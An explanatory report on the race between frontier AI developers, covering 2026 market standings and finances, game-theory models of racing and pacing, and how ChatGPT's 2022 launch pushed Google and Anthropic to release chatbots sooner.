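# Competition between AI developers: faster releases, Musk's rival to ChatGPT, and attempts to slow down together

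## The companies and what is meant by a race

A handful of companies build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that write code and do office work. The companies that train them are called *frontier developers*. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Several more are in China. They compete for customers, investors, staff and the lead. This competition matters for safety because a developer that expects a rival to launch next month has a reason to release its own model sooner and test it for less time. A developer that would rather slow down has to guess whether the others would do the same.

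### Making and selling a frontier model

The main ingredient is compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. The developer first trains a very large neural network to predict text and other data. This produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. The size of the base model still matters, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models" (9to5Google, 2026). In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how AI now speeds up AI development, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the rest of the work into engineering (writing the code, setting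 up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and which ideas to try next).

Before a model is released, staff and sometimes outside assessors test it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, for ways to misuse it, and for unintended behaviour. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's abilities and safeguards. Several developers also publish a safety policy, a set of rules that says which safeguards are required for which dangerous abilities. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

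Release means making a model available to customers or the public. A company can use a model internally well before then, so release dates give only a partial view of who is ahead. In September 2026, days after launching its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

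Developers sell access to their models by subscription or by the token, which is a fragment of a word. Google's Gemini 4 Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI also shows advertisements in ChatGPT. The revenue helps pay for compute for the next model, and investors cover the rest.

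### Why being first may pay

The clearest reason to race is to win customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI "thanks largely to its early focus on enterprise customers". A business that has built its software and habits around one model has some reason to stay with it. Customers who let a developer use records of their sessions also help it see what its model gets wrong.

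Being ahead also helps a company attract investors and staff. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argued that whichever of the two companies listed first would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry's plans to regulate itself, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) of eight- and nine-figure salaries for top engineers.

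The reason particular to this industry is that a good model can help build a better one. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which speeds up progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also runs a fixed test on each new model, asking it to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

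If such gains compound, a small lead could grow on its own, and some developers plan on that basis. Fortune (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that better coding models were a step toward AI that improves itself, and urged the company to close its gap with rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found the prospectus for Anthropic's listing even more explicit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it.

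Leads may not compound so neatly. Speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck somewhere else. At Anthropic, human reviewers became the constraint as Claude produced more code. Compute is another limit, and a rival can buy it. Events in 2026 also suggest that leads are short. Until June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring above 50 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-July six developers did, and the gap between first and second place had shrunk from four points to one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). But a developer that believes leads compound will hurry whether or not the belief is right.

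### New competitors out of distrust

Several of today's rivals exist because their founders did not trust whoever was ahead. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit so that the most powerful AI would not belong to Google alone. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after a dispute over who should control the organisation. OpenAI publicly attributed his departure to a possible conflict with the AI work at Tesla, his car company. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm because donations could not pay for the compute it wanted.

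The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and a group of former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 to build a rival focused on safety and business customers, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Musk founded xAI in 2023.

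So each attempt to correct the leading company added another competitor. This can happen even when the founders' concern is sincere, because a developer that wants influence over frontier AI has to train frontier models, which requires customers and investors. Karpf grants that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, believes his own published warnings, but argues that they come second to commercial ambition, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

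### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, entered Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in third place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The order depends on the test. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, Neon scored 59 and cost $6.86 per task, while Fable 5.2 scored 58 and cost $15.47.

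Meta is somewhat behind. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 in an early autumn edition of the Artificial Analysis index, in which the two leading models tied at 53. The firm changes its tests between editions, so scores from different months are not comparable. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 60 in July and 50 in the early autumn edition. xAI, part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, reached the group in July with Grok 4.5, which scored 54 when the leader had 60.

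The leading Chinese developers mostly publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came within three points of the top in July, but by the early-autumn edition the American leaders had advanced. Kimi K3 and Z AI's GLM-5.3 were then the best open-weight models. The third best, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 42, eleven points off the lead. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 36.

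The sums at stake are easiest to see at Anthropic and OpenAI, because they sell little besides AI. Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as Nolan (2026) summarised it in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's come from what it told investors in November, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

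| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Growth on a year earlier | about twelvefold | nearly threefold |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation sought in November | $1.4 trillion (stock-market listing) | $1.25 trillion (private funding round) |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the gap in the first row is only approximate. Compute explains much of the rest. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then swung to a loss, which it attributed mainly to buying compute at short notice. Such compute costs far more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic has now committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is more than thirteen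 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with such commitments needs its sales to keep growing fast, which creates pressure to release sooner even if no rival launches anything.

### Three kinds of rivalry

People use the word "race" for at least three things.

*Competition in a market* is the familiar kind, in which companies sell similar products, cut prices and take customers from each other, and several can prosper at once. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and cost $1.04 per task, against $2.75 for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its own price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters cost it about $600 million. Customers gain from this competition. It endangers safety when a company saves money by cutting back on testing, or when a rival is selling during the weeks that testing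 takes.

In a *race to be first*, the prize depends on the order in which developers finish. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Karpf instead sees companies racing for market share and investors' money. A developer that is three months late in a race for market share loses some sales, but it may never catch up with a rival whose AI builds its own successors. A company that believes this will accept much more risk to avoid coming second.

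*Rivalry between states* is competition between governments. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in the same month, in remarks that Axios quoted, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An agreement among American companies would not reduce this fear and might increase it. Developers can also cite China when they are more worried about a competitor in the same city, which is one reason to distinguish state rivalry from commercial rivalry when judging a company's stated motives.

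A *race dynamic* is a situation in which each developer moves faster than it otherwise would because it expects its rivals to do the same. Any of the three rivalries can, but need not, produce one.

### Pause, pacing and acting alone

Proposals for getting out of such a situation differ in how far they go. A *pause* temporarily stops the training or release of models above some level. *Pacing* deliberately slows the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. Either is *unilateral* if a single company does it without assurance that its rivals will follow.

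Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes its title from the standard model of the problem, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Anthropic argues that a unilateral pause is possible immediately but would mostly change who the front-runner is. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that outsiders could verify. This argument is reasonable, and also convenient for a company in the lead. Anthropic does act alone where it risks less. In September 2026 it committed, without waiting for others, to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its work. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will change its pace of development only with the rest of the industry.

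### What a fast release schedule proves

Releases have sped up. xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI all launched frontier models within eight days in July 2026, and Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A race could explain this, but better technology would also speed up releases. According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but even a much smaller gain would bring models out faster, even without competition.

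A company can release models more often without making faster progress if it ships four small improvements where it once shipped one large one. Neon, for example, scored one point above Google's previous release. In 2026, Google released four of its lighter Flash models in 106 days, but when Fortune counted them in early September, the flagship that customers were waiting for had still not appeared.

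The two explanations can both be true, and they reinforce each other, since AI that speeds up development also makes it more valuable to have that AI first. During the year, for example, Google moved researchers and compute to coding, which makes its later models quicker to build, and Brin's stated reason was partly that Google had fallen behind. Showing a race dynamic requires evidence about what a developer would have done without the rival, such as a launch date that moved after a competitor's announcement, a test that staff cut short to meet the new date, or an internal message giving the reason.

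## What mathematical models of an AI race predict

Economists use game theory to study how competition affects AI companies, because nobody can observe the same company developing an AI system both with and without rivals. They write down what each company wants and knows, then work out what it would do in each situation. These models leave out nearly everything about real companies, and the numbers in the examples below are invented. But the models show which conditions a race depends on, and when two of them make different predictions, the reason is often informative.

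### Two companies, two speeds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents one of the simplest models. Two countries each choose a careful or a rushed pace without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily. The arithmetic is the same for two companies.

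Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both companies move at the same pace, each has an even chance. If only one rushes, the careful one still wins 20% of the time. And if anybody rushes, both companies bear an expected loss from disaster of 1. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| Shared loss of 1 | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
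| A rushes | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful too and 7.4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2.6 by being careful and 5 by rushing. A therefore rushes whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 5 when both could have had 6. The order of the payoffs makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*: rushing alone beats mutual caution, which beats mutual rushing, which beats being careful alone.

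Now raise the shared loss from 1 to 4.

| Shared loss of 4 | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| A rushes | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

Rushing against a careful rival now brings 4.4, less than the 6 from staying careful. Mutual caution has therefore become a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which neither side gains by changing course alone. The switch happens when the loss reaches 2.4, which is the lone rusher's extra chance of winning (30 percentage points) multiplied by the gap between first and second prize (8).

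Mutual rushing also remains an equilibrium, even with a loss of 400. If B rushes, both companies face the disaster whatever A does, so A would only give up its chance of winning by holding back. This relies on the strong assumption that a second company rushing adds no danger to what the first has created. With a shared loss of 4, A should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that B will be.

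That is why trust is one of the five conditions for cooperation that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, listed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The other four correspond to cells of the table. Companies cooperate more readily when they gain a lot from mutual caution, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by rushing alone, and would all be harmed by mutual rushing. Trust decides the outcome in the second table but makes no difference in the first, where A rushes even if it is certain that B will not.

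Askell and colleagues suggested four ways to make cooperation on safety more likely: correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research and engineering problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. None of these requires companies to stop competing, since they can agree on a minimum level of safety work and still compete on everything else.

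Companies also choose more than once, which makes restraint easier to sustain, though less so the closer they believe AGI to be. Suppose that in every round before AGI arrives, two careful companies earn 2 each and two rushing ones earn 1 each, while a lone rusher earns 3 and its rival nothing. Each company promises to be careful until the other rushes, and to rush in every round after that. With the shared loss back at 1, and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in any round, keeping the promise is worth 24 and breaking it about 16. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 8 and breaking it 8.2, so each company does better by rushing.

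### How much safety a team gives up

Real companies mostly decide how far to cut safety, rather than whether to cut it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision, and later work on AI races keeps returning to its model.

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because the gaps between teams are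 usually wider than anything a team can gain by reducing safety.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then face the same decision, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. What happens if one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε?

Trimming turns a loss into a win if the team's capability was less than ε short of what it needed, which has probability ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.

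It also has an expected loss of ε/n, because its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway.

Cutting safety pays as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne),

or s = 1 where the formula would exceed 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so a disaster happens half the time. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity makes two teams perfectly safe and moves five teams up to s = 0.4.

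Adding rivals lowers the loss a team can expect from its own carelessness, because carelessness hurts the team only in races it would have won, and with more rivals it would win fewer races. In this model, the founders who started rival companies out of distrust therefore added to the danger in two ways, because they added another team and that team had high enmity.

### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

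Armstrong and colleagues worked out two more cases. In one, each team knows its own capability. In the other, every team knows everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
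| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters. To match the leader's score, the runner-up has to be less safe by Δ. If the leader's AI works with probability s and the level of enmity is e, the runner-up would then win with an AI that works with probability s − Δ, instead of accepting the s(1 − e) it gets from letting the leader win. This stops being worthwhile when s falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the leader runs a 90% risk of disaster because the runner-up is so close. Under ignorance, the same team would have chosen a middling level of safety suited to an average race.

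A team that knows only its own capability takes the most risk when it is weak, because it probably will not win and so loses little by making a victory more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, each sets its safety at half its capability. This is never above the 0.5 it would have chosen without knowing its capability, and is usually well below it.

Taken at face value, this is a reason not to publish test results, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms continuously choose a speed between zero and full, while safety knowledge advances at its own fixed pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm sees what the other has done and can respond. But if firms can hide progress until they release it, a firm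 that cheats builds a larger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to maintain.

The two results differ because of timing. In Armstrong's model, teams learn where they stand and then choose only once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms see what their rival is doing now and can respond. Publishing a system card gives rivals some of both kinds of information, since it shows how close the race is and whether anyone has sped up. Frontier developers release new AI models every few weeks and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model looks like the better guide.

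It also gives some reason for hope. Suppose that moving together at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Slowing to the pace of safety then lowers profit growth by ten percentage points a year. If the chance of disaster is constant once the firms are past the safety line, they do better by pacing when that chance exceeds roughly 10% a year. (That is a very high tolerance for disaster, but these firms count only their own profits.) They may still fail to pace, because each could profit at the other's expense by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms race, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. In the two tables above, by contrast, rushing was always stable. Pacing can hold at high risk here because a firm that pauses can expect its rival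 to hold back too, to avoid disaster.

### More companies and less safety

In a May working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) added budgets and market structure. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, the model also assumes that firms see enormous value in being first.

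Splitting the same total resources among more firms means a larger share goes to speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to bring doom. This is probably partly because, as in Armstrong's formula, a firm's safety spending makes a difference only if that firm wins, and any one firm seldom wins when many compete.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Firms in a smaller field expect to benefit from achieving AGI, but those in a larger one race even though its expected value is negative. A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose whoever builds AGI faces a 10% chance of a catastrophe, which it values at −100, and a 90% chance of a prize worth 8. Building AGI is then worth 7.2 − 10, or −2.8, so the firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if it drops out and a rival builds AGI with the same risk, the firm still faces the 10% chance of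 catastrophe but can't win the prize, which leaves it with −10. In Dziuda's words, the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while building it at full speed, though it doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different way, and calls the range of conditions in which firms race at an expected loss the "suicide region". It concludes that even an existential threat will not restrain the players, which conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh. Much seems to depend on what the winner gains. If the winner gains control over everyone else, the loser has nothing left to protect by holding back, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms both keep earning money unless there is a disaster.

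UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down, and all of them can end up better off. The effect also appears in Armstrong's model. Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 1, e = 1 and no information, and one is bound to a safety level of s = 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5. The other team's best choice then rises to about 0.62, because it can win without reducing safety as much. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 34%, and expected payoffs rise from 0.25 to 0.30 for the committed team and to 0.36 for its rival.

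The free team gains more than the committed one, so each would prefer that the other commit first. And once the rival has moved up to 0.62, the committed team would do best by dropping back to about 0.57, so its promise means little if it can quietly break it. Dario Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company pulls its rivals along, but this needs some answer to both problems.

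Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the wish to go second. In their model, two firms choose when to stop developing for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each sees at once that the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, they stop after a limited amount of development. If each learns late that the other has stopped, each holds out to make sure that its rival stops first, and with very slow detection they may race for ever. They may also do so if each thinks the other is too likely to be a zealot who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei telling an audience in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. A company could say that in either of the tables above, since mutual caution beats mutual rushing in both, but what matters is whether it would keep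 its word once its rivals had stopped.

In the working paper's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the field is below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, presumably because firms that expect to gain from AGI spend part of the extra money on making it work. A limit on compute would then make AGI less safe, because it would reduce resources for safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, more resources make AGI less safe, so a limit helps. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below that size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

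Whether more firms mean more danger depends on the model. In an earlier paper by one of the three authors, Polborn (2025), the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. In Armstrong's model, extra teams also lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams that gamble are then less likely to win.

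### When rivalry makes products safer

In most industries, companies compete on safety as well as speed. Askell and colleagues asked why drug makers, who also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make a drug company pay for its own failures. Such costs change the first table in a way that a larger shared disaster cannot. Suppose a company that rushes bears an expected cost of its own, in damages and lost customers. If that cost exceeds 1.4, the company no longer gains by rushing against a careful rival. If it exceeds 2.4, the company does not gain by rushing even when its rival rushes, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

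Business customers demand reliability from AI, and a model that ignores instructions or deletes files loses sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that for many kinds of accident "fierce competition should induce considerable safety investment". It makes an exception for catastrophes, where it finds that frontier developers neglect research, and points to stories of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. This division makes sense because a customer notices an unreliable assistant within a day but cannot detect a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model helps someone build a weapon. Askell and colleagues add that victims who never bought the product cannot punish the company by leaving, and that a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

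*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability can deter companies from risking even an existential disaster, because small and large failures would come from the same flaw. A company that does not know in advance how badly its model will fail has to guard against the small failures it can be sued for, and the same precautions protect against the large ones. This works only if small and large failures do share a cause.

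Competition can also make companies wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each choose whether to release now or test privately and release later. If their systems are built alike and likely to share flaws, each firm can learn about its own system from the other's release, so each would prefer the other to go first. When private tests are poor, firms may then release later than would be best for their combined profits. A strong first-mover advantage makes them more likely to release too early. In some cases each firm rushes only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, which is realistic for a chatbot, but a company can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

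### One winner, costly safety, shared harm

Most of these models assume that one company wins. So far none has, and several developers sell competing models. Askell and colleagues raised the possibility of a perpetual race to stay ahead, and noted that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In the first table, raising the value of second place from 2 to 8 cuts the reward for rushing from 2.4 to 0.6, which is less than the shared loss of 1, so mutual caution becomes stable. The case for a single winner depends on leads compounding, but companies will race if they believe this, even if it is false.

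The assumption that safety work slows a company down holds for work that only delays a release, such as another month of testing for dangerous abilities. But much safety work also improves the product, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that safety work and product improvement are hard to tell apart. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Racing also causes harm that the simpler models leave out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. It also makes tests less useful, because a company that can't risk stopping gets little from learning that it should. These problems affect a careful company as much as its rivals, however much of its budget it gives to safety.

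Outside extreme cases such as extinction, the least realistic assumption is that harm falls on everyone equally. A wave of cyberattacks, for example, would mostly hurt people who have no stake in any AI company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A developer that bears only part of the loss has less to lose than society does, which moves it back towards the prisoner's dilemma. Developers also disagree about how large the danger is, and if Polborn's earlier model is right, the most reckless of them determines how fast they all move.

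### Predictions that real cases could check

The formula for public capabilities implies that safety suffers most when the runner-up is close. If so, we would expect a developer to test for longer when it has a clear lead and for less time when a rival catches up. Comparing testing times with the gaps between models would check this, if the comparison accounts for faster testing tools.

The models give different predictions about how rivals respond when one developer holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, they go on as before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down if the commitment is credible. A company that delays an AI model for safety reasons therefore creates something close to an experiment, especially if its rivals had already announced release dates and it is possible to see whether they kept them.

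A race is hard to distinguish from impatience. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to hurry into three parts: impatience, meaning a preference for money now over money later; the fact that others bear some of the danger; and competition with rivals. Only the last is a race dynamic, and an agreement among rivals would not reduce impatience. A launch date that changes right after a rival's announcement suggests competition.

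A final prediction is that the safety work developers cut first under pressure depends on why they invest in safety. If they do so mainly because of customers and courts, they would likely protect what buyers notice, such as reliability and defences against data leaks, and cut tests for rare catastrophes first. If they mainly fear a disaster that would ruin them too, they would likely cut those tests last.

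## ChatGPT's launch and the response of Google and Microsoft, 2022–2023

ChatGPT's launch was the first real test of these predictions. It is fairly well documented, because Google employees talked to reporters at the time and former OpenAI insiders later testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Within four months of the launch, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had each released a chatbot.

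| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's management reportedly declares a "code red" |
| January 23, 2023 | Microsoft announces a third investment in OpenAI |
| February 6 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard, and opens it to selected testers |
| February 7 | Microsoft presents a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot |
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
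| March 21 | Google starts opening Bard to the public in the US and UK |

Some of these events were responses to earlier ones, but all four companies had been working on chatbots before ChatGPT came out.

### What Google and Anthropic had held back

Google never released LaMDA, its language model built for conversation, to the public. The model became known when a researcher claimed that it was sentient, as Pleasant (2023) recalls in *Google Opens Access to Bard, its Answer to ChatGPT*. Google was wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of putting it into search, according to employees quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Even Google's engineers could struggle to get access to its best models, and some tested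 ideas on other companies' models instead. Some staff thought holding the technology back was a mistake, because public feedback would improve it faster.

There were precedents for Google's caution. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) mentions a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist abuse on Twitter in 2016, which the company withdrew in less than a day. Meta had more recently taken down a bot trained on scientific papers after it made up studies.

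Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published six days before Claude's general release, explains that the company had begun deploying the model because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then, releasing Claude would do less to push the public frontier forward.

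Dario Amodei has since explained the delay more in terms of rivalry. He said on a podcast in February 2026, NDTV reported, that Anthropic had feared starting "an arms race" that would leave it too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had started one, Anthropic felt free to release Claude. Amodei thought that the world had "gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for Time, Perrigo put the likely cost at billions of dollars. But Anthropic had only about 50 employees in 2022 and might have struggled to serve millions of users, so the delay may have cost it less.

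Amodei compared the decision to a prisoner's dilemma, and it resembles the cell of the table where only one company is careful. But it is a poor test of whether a credible commitment to safety makes rivals slow down, because Anthropic had made no public commitment for them to respond to.

### Why OpenAI launched when it did

OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to get users' feedback. It acknowledged that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, usually guessed what an unclear question meant instead of asking, and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. It also expected its content filter to miss some unsafe material. OpenAI called the launch a step in *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of systems and using what people find in each to make the next one safer. It had already done this with GPT-3, an earlier language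 model, and Codex, a model for writing code.

The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, according to the report, its managers told staff to release a chatbot quickly using an older model, partly because they feared that a rival would release one first. The Atlantic later reported that the rival was Anthropic. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

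Other evidence is consistent with this account but does not confirm it. ChatGPT came from a series of models that had finished training in early 2022, so the training schedule does not explain the launch in late November, although OpenAI needed some of the time in between to train the model for dialogue. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time of the launch, testified in 2026 that the board learned of it from social media, according to the Daily Journal. That could mean that managers were in a hurry or that they considered the launch too minor to mention. Toner gave it as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy. OpenAI may well have wanted both to get feedback and to be first.

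If the reports are right, Anthropic's restraint partly backfired, because the model it held back to avoid a race helped to start one. OpenAI could have learned from rumours that a rival had a strong chatbot, but not that the rival meant to keep it private. Amodei's estimate of a few months gained assumes that OpenAI would have launched no later without Claude.

### Google changes its standards

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. By December 22, the New York Times had reported that Google saw a threat to its search business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). Sundar Pichai moved several teams to AI products, and Google planned to present 20 such products in 2023, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to the World Economic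 Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). A Google employee told Fortune (2023) that the company had brought its AI timelines forward and was "trying to respond super quickly".

This affected safety work at Google, according to Bloomberg's sources. Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group that upholds the company's AI principles and said that faster releases might require compromises. Google scores its products on several measures of readiness before launch. Child safety would still need 100%, but for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, 80% or 85% might now be enough, instead of 99%.

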